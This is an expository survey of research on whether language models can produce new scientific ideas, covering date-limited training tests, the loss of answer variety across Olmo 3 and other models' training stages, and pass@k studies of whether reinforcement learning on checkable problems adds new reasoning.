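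Collins's distinction between closed and open problems also doesn't match the distinction between calculating and forming concepts. In May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Mullainathan regards this as a genuine conceptual advance because the AI introduced new, small-scale abstractions, although it also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. Collins's argument is stronger for sciences in which people still disagree about what counts as data, because researchers there use tacit judgement to decide which of many strange ideas deserve a year's work.

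### Sutton on learning from examples

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner best known for work on reinforcement learning, argues that purely generative models can't make discoveries, because discovery requires evaluating new ideas and developing the good ones. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he reasons that such a model learns from examples and produces output that resembles them, so the examples usually deserve the credit when the output is good. Truly novel output goes beyond the examples, and the model has no way to tell whether it is any good. On factual questions, people call such output hallucination.

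The argument applies to text prediction and supervised fine-tuning, but not to training on checkable problems, which rewards a right answer whether or not anyone has written anything similar. Sutton's argument is therefore a case for adding such training. It still applies where nobody can check the answers, as in quantum gravity, because a reward model trained on people's preferences can only reward what people already find convincing.

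Even a model trained purely by imitation can contribute to a discovery if something else does the evaluating. If one reply in a thousand contains a new and correct proof, a proof verifier can pick it out, even if the model couldn't tell it from the other 999. Sutton's claim is therefore about a model working alone. In practice, a model's usefulness for discovery also depends on how often good new ideas turn up among its attempts and how much work it takes to recognise them.

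### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, February 2026). He would consider an AI that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader test of whether an AI system can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs. An advantage of testing for rediscovery is that nobody disputes the importance of general relativity, whereas RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted that some experts would call AI's ideas groundbreaking while others dismissed them as obvious.

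If a model passed the test, that would refute the claim that a model trained on text is structurally incapable of producing such a theory, as long as the experimenters didn't put the key idea into the prompt and reported how many replies they generated and how they chose among them. If a physicist who knew the answer had sorted through a million replies, the physicist would have supplied the judgement that Collins and Sutton consider essential.

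The cutoff year for the training text matters too, because Einstein had the equivalence principle in 1907 and had published it by 1911. A model that had read those papers would start with the axiom that Zahavy considers out of reach. Much of the remaining work would be the search for equations, which Zahavy thinks a model could manage. A test of whether a model could arrive at the axiom on its own would need training text that stops at the end of 1906.

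A failure would show much less, because nearly every physicist in 1911 failed as well. A model might also fail because it was bad at physics, so the experimenters would first need to check that it could solve ordinary problems of the period.

### Date-limited models so far

Telling a current model to forget everything after 1911 does not reliably remove its later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a survey of such work. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, but a model that has read about a discovery may still recognise it. The cleaner method is to train a model from scratch on old text.

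One of the largest such models is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. That is less than a twentieth of the 5.9 trillion tokens used for Olmo 3, and the text is of poor quality because every page had to be scanned. In controlled tests, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. An English corpus is also poorly suited to the 1911 test, because Einstein published in German.

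Later knowledge still gets into the training data through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Despite a filter for anachronisms, talkie learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later knowledge also got in when Levine and colleagues trained it to hold a conversation, because they used a current Claude model to judge its replies. After this stage, an earlier version answered in listicles.

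Leaks are difficult to detect. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test with questions on 2,344 historical events, in which correct answers about events after the cutoff indicate a leak. But a weak model may also fail to recall events from before the cutoff, in which case its ignorance of later events does not show that there was no leak. The test is therefore more informative for models that recall facts well.

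The results so far are modest. Given example programs in Python, a language invented some 60 years after talkie's cutoff, the model wrote a few correct programs, all of them single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, it was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This required some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, but it is far from inventing a new theory.

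Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tested whether a model trained only on text from before 1900 could rediscover modern physics. The model has 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 22 billion tokens, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*. Hla described to it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about an elevator. 张 reports that it mostly failed, imitating the phrasing of old physics books without relating the phenomena to each other. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 explanation of the photoelectric effect, but didn't develop the idea. This is poor evidence for Zahavy's thesis, because the model couldn't do the reasoning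 that Zahavy expects of a capable model, even though the elevator prompt supplied much of the leap. Its failure probably reflects its size and training text more than any barrier to new concepts.

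## Experiments on preference training and the variety of answers

Most developers publish only the finished model, but a few also release versions saved partway through training. Outsiders can then put the same question to the base model and each later version to see when the answers start to become more alike. The theory predicts that preference training will reduce the variety of answers. It did in one detailed experiment of this kind, but most of the loss occurred before preference training began.

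### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One is the base model. Three are stages of Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and three are stages of Instruct, which answers directly. Both models went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

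Each version answered every prompt 16 times. The 15 tasks included summaries, school mathematics, short programs, stories and questions on which people's values differ, and most tasks had 500 prompts. The main measure is the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers to the same prompt. A score of 0 means that all 16 answers have the same meaning, and a score near 1 means that they have little in common. For Think, Karouzos and colleagues compared only the final answers, without the reasoning.

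The base model scored 0.32 on average, the finished Think model 0.12 and the finished Instruct model 0.11. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

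DPO reduced the variety of answers very little in Think but was a major cause of the loss in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data, since both models went through the same kinds of training. Think learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers from just two reasoning models, which removed most of the variety and left little for DPO to remove. Instruct learned from a broader mix of sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models, and still had a fair amount of variety when DPO began.

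But Instruct's developers started from the fine-tuned version of Think, which had already lost 62%, rather than from the base model. The −38 in the table therefore reflects a large loss followed by a partial recovery. On a typical task, the broader examples restored about 40% of what Think's fine-tuning had removed. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to make a model's answers more varied, but the two rows are a poor comparison of the datasets because the starting points also differ. A clean test would change only the number of source models. Karouzos and colleagues leave that test to future work and claim only that the location of the loss varies with the data.

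The experiment also provides little evidence about human raters' preference for familiar text. Think's preference pairs compared a large model's reply with a small model's, and Instruct's data also included pairs that a GPT model had judged. If a preference for familiar text contributed to Instruct's 23% loss, it probably came from a model rather than from human raters.

RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety but was much less reliable. On a single attempt, its versions solved 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. An LLM judge rated RL-Zero's stories about level with the base model's. It preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although those stories were about 63% less varied.

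Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes the answers uniform. They made Think answer directly by starting its reply with an empty reasoning section. Its accuracy fell, steeply in geometry and programming, but its answers were almost as uniform as before.

Other model families lose variety in a similar pattern to Instruct. Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model continue poems at different stages of its training. On a scale where 100% is the maximum variety, the base model scored 45.4%, the fine-tuned model 20.8% and the model after DPO 10.8%. Fine-tuning removed 54% of the base model's variety, and DPO removed another 22% of it.

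Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used a simpler test. They told models to choose among options with given odds, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and repeated the request 200 times. They measured error as the share of replies that would have to change to match the odds. For OLMo 2, an earlier model from the same developer as Olmo 3, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after training on checkable problems. DPO therefore raised the error about as much as fine-tuning did. But the error also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, whose developer describes fine-tuning and no RLHF, so a model can lose the ability to match given odds without preference training.

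Jang and colleagues also varied the strength of fine-tuning. They took the difference between OLMo 2's parameters before and after fine-tuning and added different fractions of it to the base model. Adding all of it gave an error of 0.32, and adding 125% of it gave 0.41. Additional training does not always have this effect. A version of Qwen 2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code, followed the odds slightly better than its base model did. These results suggest that training on instructions is a cause, and they don't depend on comparing two models with different histories. However, all three base models that Jang and colleagues tested failed when the odds were spread unevenly over five options.

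### Variety lost with the wrong answers

Some of the lost variety may have been wrong answers. Only a loss of variety among correct answers counts against preference training or any other training stage. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two kinds of loss on six tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured how much variety fell across all answers, then how much of that fall remained when they compared only correct answers. On IFEval, which consists of requests that set checkable conditions on the form of the reply, 83% of the fall remained. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, only 38% remained, so most of the lost variety came from programs that didn't work. On the mathematics tasks, 57% to 64% remained.

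On HumanEval, another set of programming exercises, less than 10% of the fall in variety remained. This may be an underestimate, because the measure suits prose better than code. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of the programs instead, Think's correct solutions looked more uniform than the base model's.

The contrast between IFEval and MBPP makes sense because many different texts can meet a condition on length or format, while a short programming exercise has fewer sensible solutions. A model that settles on one kind of answer therefore loses more acceptable alternatives on IFEval. Frontier questions may resemble IFEval in having many defensible answers, though they lack its automatic test. The percentages cover post-training as a whole, so they don't show how much of the narrowing DPO caused.

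When a model's correct answers become less varied, asking it again helps less. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score on GSM8K by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around popular misconceptions, the most common answer was right less often than a single answer, so a researcher who treated agreement among a model's replies as evidence would be misled. This drop in accuracy occurred with every model tested, including the base model, so post-training can't be the only reason.

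### Similar answers from different companies' models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that when one model keeps giving the same answer, switching to another company's model helps less than one might expect. They collected 50 replies from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as for a slogan, a product description or a metaphor. They studied more than 70 models and report 25 in detail.

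They measured how similar two replies were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, replies from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a line of phone cases shared whole phrases. Two models, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, returned the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

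Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers look more alarming than they are. As a point of reference, Jiang and colleagues reported that replies to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Two replies to the same request will score much higher even if they disagree, because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 0.8.

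Part of the effect remains after this correction. In the original study, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas.

The metaphor for time is the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues described the replies as two clusters, a larger one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparison in each reply. The river appeared in 90% of replies from 43 of the original models and 81% of replies from 15 newer ones. Weaving appeared in only 3% of the original replies, which also included many other rare comparisons. The models therefore agreed on the river even more than the two clusters suggest. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

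People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study shows that the models' answers are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

For simpler tasks, some human data predate that problem. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, asked ten open models to match words with colours and to judge which animals or politicians are most alike. They varied the prompts and sampling settings to imitate a population of individuals. No model's simulated individuals varied as much as real people in their colour choices, and only a few models without preference training reached the human level on the similarity questions. Preference-trained versions were usually at least as uniform as their counterparts, though the Gemma models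 were an exception in some colour tests.

Jiang and colleagues list shared training text, training on other models' output and post-training among the possible reasons why models from different companies give similar answers. Their study compares finished models, so it can't separate these causes. If shared training text is a cause, even base models from different companies would tend towards the same answers.

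Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 replies, then compared the ratings with scores from reward models and LLM judges. The scores matched people's ratings less well among replies that people liked about equally. A reward model may therefore score one answer above another that people like just as much, and the training objective can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in the probability of each answer. Some of the mismatch is a statistical effect, because any correlation weakens when the items compared differ less in quality.

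### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a different prompt can recover lost answers. In their method, Verbalized Sampling, the user asks the model for five responses at once, each with a numerical probability, and tells it to sample them from the full range of possible responses. In another version, the user asks only for responses with a probability below 10%. The method doesn't require access to the model's parameters.

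The reasoning is that post-training pushes a model towards the most typical reply to a prompt. The most typical reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, but the most typical reply to a request for a set of jokes with probabilities should reflect the range of jokes in the training text.

In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly, averaged across models. The score rose from 11.4% to 21.9% for poems, from 22.2% to 34.7% for stories and from 30.0% to 62.5% for jokes. Much of the gain came from asking for a list. Asking for five responses without probabilities raised the scores to 18.3%, 29.6% and 58.8%, which is two thirds of the gain for poems, about 60% for stories and nearly 90% for jokes.

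Human raters also noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they gave pairs of jokes an average of 1.83 under direct prompting, 2.93 when the model had written a list and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. The increase for poems was smaller, from 1.90 to 2.39.

Zhang and colleagues compared Tulu 3 with its base model. After DPO, direct prompting kept 24% of the base model's variety in poems, while Verbalized Sampling kept about 67%. Post-training had therefore made many alternatives unlikely under an ordinary prompt without erasing them.

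Jang and colleagues found a related gap in GPT-4o between stating probabilities and following them. When they told it to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it chose A in all 200 replies, though it could state the correct split when asked. The prompt already contained that split, so their test on opinion surveys is more convincing. They asked the model to estimate how Americans had answered 100 survey questions. Its error was 0.22 when it estimated the percentages directly and 0.46 when it answered as 100 simulated people, one at a time.

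Such prompts are of limited use to a researcher because they recover what the training text already contains. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model directly to name a US state, it answered California 95% of the time. Under Verbalized Sampling, the probabilities it gave closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. If the prompt worked this well for hypotheses, those that are rare in the literature would still come up rarely. Asking only for improbable responses should produce more of them, but it doesn't make them more likely to be right.

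Automatic scores can also exaggerate the effect of a new prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, including one that told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery. The poet prompt nearly tripled the variety of the pooled replies on one measure of how many directions they spread in. When a language model sorted the replies by their main idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The most common idea did become less dominant.

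Conversely, a score may miss sameness that readers would notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening even when the training method was designed to preserve diversity.

### Contrary evidence and an early mistake

In 2022, users of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 noticed that it gave oddly fixed answers. When they asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while an older base model spread its choices fairly evenly. OpenAI had trained the model by supervised fine-tuning, on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had given the top score. It documented this only later, and at first many people assumed it had used RLHF and blamed that for the fixed answers.

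OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 itself with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters still influenced the model, since their scores decided which outputs it would imitate, and some of those outputs may have come from other models that were trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI did use RLHF, based on human comparisons, for the next version, text-davinci-003, and the preference for 97 disappeared on the same prompt. When researchers tried several other prompts, neither the base model nor the RLHF model was consistently more varied. The mistake about text-davinci-002's training lasted for months because outsiders could see only the finished model, and they have the same difficulty with today's commercial models.

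Some post-trained models give answers that are more varied than people's. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares four small models with human data. In opinion surveys, three of the four repeated an answer 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people from the same demographic group. In programming, both Gemma models wrote more uniform programs than people had, but both Qwen models wrote more varied ones. The extra variety may not be useful, because the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Faulty programs could account for some of the difference, as they did for much of the base model's variety on MBPP.

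In the same experiments, fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human survey answers brought all four models within 10% of the human level of variety. With small amounts of data, the model that had started closest to that level became much more uniform before it recovered. Together with the partial recovery of Olmo 3 Instruct, this is good evidence that imitation does not always narrow a model, and that supervised fine-tuning does so when the examples are narrow or few.

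### Rare answers and scientific ideas

The measures in these experiments mostly reflect common answers, whereas a scientist may be looking for a rare one. In the invented drought example, 80% of a model's replies propose the sugar, 15% the cell wall, 4% the DNA-repair enzyme and 1% the virus, which is the only unpublished idea. Two replies chosen at random propose different mechanisms 33.6% of the time. If training eliminated the virus and its 1% went to the enzyme, that figure would fall only to 33.5%. If training instead shifted replies from the sugar to the cell wall, leaving them at 48% and 47%, the figure would rise to 54.7% even though the replies contained no new ideas.

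Small samples add to the problem. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers for each prompt, and a batch of that size has only about a 15% chance of including an answer with a probability of 1%. Their results are good evidence of what a user typically sees, but weak evidence of what might turn up in a thousand attempts.

The tasks are also far from research. The experiments that follow a model through its training stages use poems, stories, summaries, short programs, school mathematics and games of chance, and none requires the model to explain a result that nobody understands. Training could therefore narrow the range of a model's stories without narrowing the range of its scientific hypotheses, or the reverse. Base models' greater variety also doesn't reliably make them less conventional about science, since they don't consistently propose more null hypotheses (predictions that an expected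 effect is absent) than post-trained models do.

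## Whether training on checkable problems adds new reasoning

Training on checkable problems caused little of Olmo 3's loss of variety, but developers rely on it heavily to improve mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it more likely to produce solutions that the base model already produced occasionally. In the second case, habits learned from existing text would limit which unconventional solutions this training could find.

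### Learning from a group of attempts

This training scores each attempt against the average of its group, so it strongly reinforces a rare success. If one attempt in eight is right, the correct one scores +2.6 and the others score −0.4 each. If all eight fail, the group contributes nothing to training.

When a model solves a problem with probability p, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that this happens to 43% of groups if p is 10%, 92% if it is 1% and 98% if it is 0.2%. A failed group doesn't reward wrong answers, but updates from easier problems still change how the model approaches the hard one, because the same parameters produce the answers to every problem. Zhou argues that a rare correct solution can fade this way before any group includes it. The optimum of the objective with a KL penalty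 would preserve that solution, so its disappearance would come from limited sampling.

### Success over many attempts

Pass@k shows whether such solutions have faded. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

To estimate the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts, researchers sample n attempts, count the c right ones, and calculate the probability that k attempts chosen at random from the n include a right one. This probability is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Researchers then average the estimates over a set of problems.

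Suppose training makes a model much better at one problem and worse at another:

| | Base model, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | Trained model, 1 attempt | Trained model, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 2% | 99.4% | 0.05% | 12% |
| Problem B | 20% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Average | 11% | 99.7% | 45% | 56% |

The trained model succeeds four times as often on a single attempt, but in 256 attempts it will probably fail to solve a problem that the base model almost always solves in the same number. Zhou calls this pattern pass@k inversion. The base model's advantage is useful only to someone who has a way to check the answers.

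### The claim that training only makes existing solutions likelier

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models generally overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

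They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. The table gives its results on 821 other problems from the collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%. But the early loss is small and depends on the algorithm. Three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared left pass@256 on the unseen problems very slightly above the base model's.

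The overlap between the problems the two models solved is better evidence that training added little. The 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, had 30 problems. The base model solved 23 of them at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. But in a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed.

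Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model. Their evidence included a test in which the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's replies, but the test covered only two problems, with 16 replies from each model.

By contrast, a seven-billion-parameter model that learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Pass@k can therefore show when training expands the range of problems a model can solve, which makes the lack of expansion after reinforcement learning more informative.

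### Where the losses occur

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times and then sorted 3,000 problems by how often the base model solved them. Losses were concentrated among problems the base model solved about 0.2% to 10% of the time, where pass@256 fell by 39 points. Training had little effect on problems the base model almost never solved.

In a second set of runs, Zhou treated a problem as hard if the original base model failed all eight attempts at it. Training on these problems applied only a penalty for moving away from the base model. On the unseen Omni-MATH problems, pass@256 rose to 73.0%, compared with 68.3% after ordinary training, and pass@1 rose from 25.1% to 29.0%. If these figures hold up, a model can become more reliable without losing rare solutions.

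There are reasons to be cautious about Zhou's results. Zhou reports that ordinary training lost an average of 654 problems in the vulnerable group but only 201 overall, which is impossible if both counts refer to the same 3,000 problems. Zhou also describes a much longer training run than Yue and colleagues, yet the scores for the base model and the first trained run match theirs to the decimal, so they may not be an independent replication. The 3,000 problems were not used in training, so failed groups could have harmed performance on them only indirectly, through what the model learned from other problems.

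### Which decisions training changes

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined the individual tokens in replies as well as the scores. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model generate replies, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. These substitutions affected only about 4% of positions, but they raised the base model's pass@1 to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training.

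Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model habitually did, was enough to recover 35% of the gain. Later word choices mattered more but were hard to imitate with a simple rule. Trained models often write "Wait" before checking their work, but when the base model was forced to write it at places chosen by a fixed rule, pass@1 fell to 4.5%. In successful replies to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the replaced tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

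Small changes can redirect a whole argument because the base model continues from each borrowed token. The hybrid's replies were nearly twice as long as the base model's. In one, a borrowed "Wait" was followed by a check for solutions counted twice.

The researchers also tested whether making the base model's likely replies even more likely would work as well as training. They sampled its replies roughly in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the trained model. On the harder AIME problems, it gave no consistent gain. Training on checkable problems therefore does more than favour the base model's most conventional replies. Yue and colleagues could still be right that training favours *correct* replies the base model could already produce, including rare ones.

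Over 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems, the trained model 61.4% and the hybrid 67.5%. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. A random mix of whole replies from the base and trained models, in proportions that matched the hybrid's pass@1, solved only about 61%. The trained model's choices can thus be useful in text more varied than its own. Zhang, Lu and colleagues point out that these results don't show that training created reasoning unavailable to the base model.

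### Reaching problems the base model could not solve

A model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, so one remedy is to give it some successful examples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tried this with five models of seven or eight billion parameters, in three rounds. Each round began with 256 attempts at every training problem, to find the ones at or just beyond the model's limit. A teacher model then wrote worked solutions to 20 of those problems, and the model being trained learned to imitate the solutions before doing reinforcement learning on a wider selection of problems.

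The new method raised average pass@256 on two years of AIME problems and MATH-500 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed a test problem on all 256 attempts. The new method solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases that the starting models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

This is evidence that a training programme can move the limit, but not that reinforcement learning alone did so. The teacher's solutions may have introduced new methods, and the main comparison doesn't include a model that received them without reinforcement learning. The count of 538 may also be too high, because it includes 86 unsolved problems for one model whose test scores imply only 53. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. A model that DeepSeek had already taught to reason solved none of the 2024 AIME problems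 on one attempt. If the prompt or a length limit lowered its score, some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish an answer in the required form.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) separated these possibilities in a much simpler setting. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters learned two operations on a five-digit string. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both. A program checked every intermediate string, so models got no credit for reaching the right final answer by luck.

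After learning each operation separately, the three models performed them almost perfectly but solved none of 150 problems that combined them, with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning then did not improve two of the models, but the third, Gemma, reached an average pass@1 of 48%. According to its training records, Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, which was apparently enough for it to start learning.

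A small number of worked combinations had a similar effect on the other two. With 100 examples, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6% of the test problems on one attempt and 18% within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 45% and 48%. With 300 examples, the model was already good at the task, and most of the further gain was in its success rate on a single attempt. Training could therefore either extend the range of problems a model solved in practice or mainly make it more reliable, depending on how good it already was at the task.

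Other experiments found that models could combine what they knew in new ways. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than in training and with forms of arithmetic expression they had not practised. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills when models had first learned the component skills.

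The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that precedes it. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. When they applied it directly to the same unfinished base models, both measures rose. But 32 attempts may be too few to reveal a later reversal, and Yue and colleagues also started from base models in their mathematics tests. *INFUSER* (2026) tested up to 128 attempts. Its trained version of Qwen3-8B stayed ahead of the base model on four mathematics benchmarks, but on a general reasoning benchmark the base model caught up after only four attempts.

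### What pass@k can and cannot establish

A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts it would produce almost any proof. Saying that the base model could already produce a particular proof is therefore true but uninformative. Suppose a proof needs ten unusual steps and the base model takes each with a probability of 10%. It completes the proof once in ten billion attempts on average. If training on simpler problems raised each probability to 90%, the model would succeed about 35% of the time. Training would only have made an already possible proof more likely, but a researcher could then expect to get it in a few attempts instead of billions.

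A lower pass@256 means that a solution has become rarer, not that it has disappeared. In the earlier example, the trained model still has a 0.05% chance of solving problem A on each attempt, so about 10,000 attempts would give it the base model's 99.4% success rate. The usual sampling settings lower pass@256 further, because they exclude the least probable tokens at each step and can make a rare approach impossible. These settings don't fully explain the gap, however. When Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of a trained model's replies to match the base model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts.

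Another difficulty is that short answers can be guessed, given enough attempts. Random guessing would solve a given AIME problem within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers. The starting model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts, but random guessing would almost certainly have done the same.

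One proposed measure counts only the problems that a model solves in at least a chosen share of its attempts. On five unfamiliar kinds of mathematics problem, the starting model solved 15% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, and a trained version solved 23%. When the required share was four fifths, the figures were 1% and 12%. This measure excludes most lucky guesses, but it also excludes genuine solutions that a model rarely finds. Such solutions can still be useful, since a mathematician with a proof verifier could use a proof that appeared once in 10,000 attempts.

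Guessing can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They found the same reversal in programming, where a program must pass a set of tests. They also read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and five of six AIME problems. Other researchers have tried to automate this check with LLM judges, but *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that inserting errors into the reasoning barely changed how often the judges accepted it.

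The main weakness of this evidence is the small scale of the experiments. The models have at most 32 billion parameters, and even Zhou's relatively long run used only eight graphics processors and about two million attempts. Leading laboratories train much larger models with far more computing power. A stronger base model solves more problems at least occasionally, so it has more successes to learn from, and each newly learned skill may bring further problems within reach. But longer training reduced pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' main experiment, and they left open whether a larger training effort would reverse this. Leading models have since produced research-level proofs, but outsiders can't test how often the unreleased base models would have found the same arguments.

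## Tests on problems with no published answer or little prior data

Outsiders can't examine the base models behind the leading commercial systems, but they can test the finished products. Published problems make poor tests because the answers may be in a model's training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites an experiment in which some models did up to 8% worse on newly written school mathematics questions than on the well-known GSM8K set. A model can't have memorised the answer to an unpublished problem, though its training data may still include a great deal about the methods needed to solve it.

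### Fifty unpublished results in theoretical physics

In spring 2026 Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave a leading model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). Raju and a colleague then asked other physicists for similar problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting set of 50 problems.

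Each problem had to come from current research and have a known solution that was easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Some contributors used results from their own notes. More often, contributors changed a problem from one of their recent papers enough to give it a new answer. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less without AI, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty much longer.

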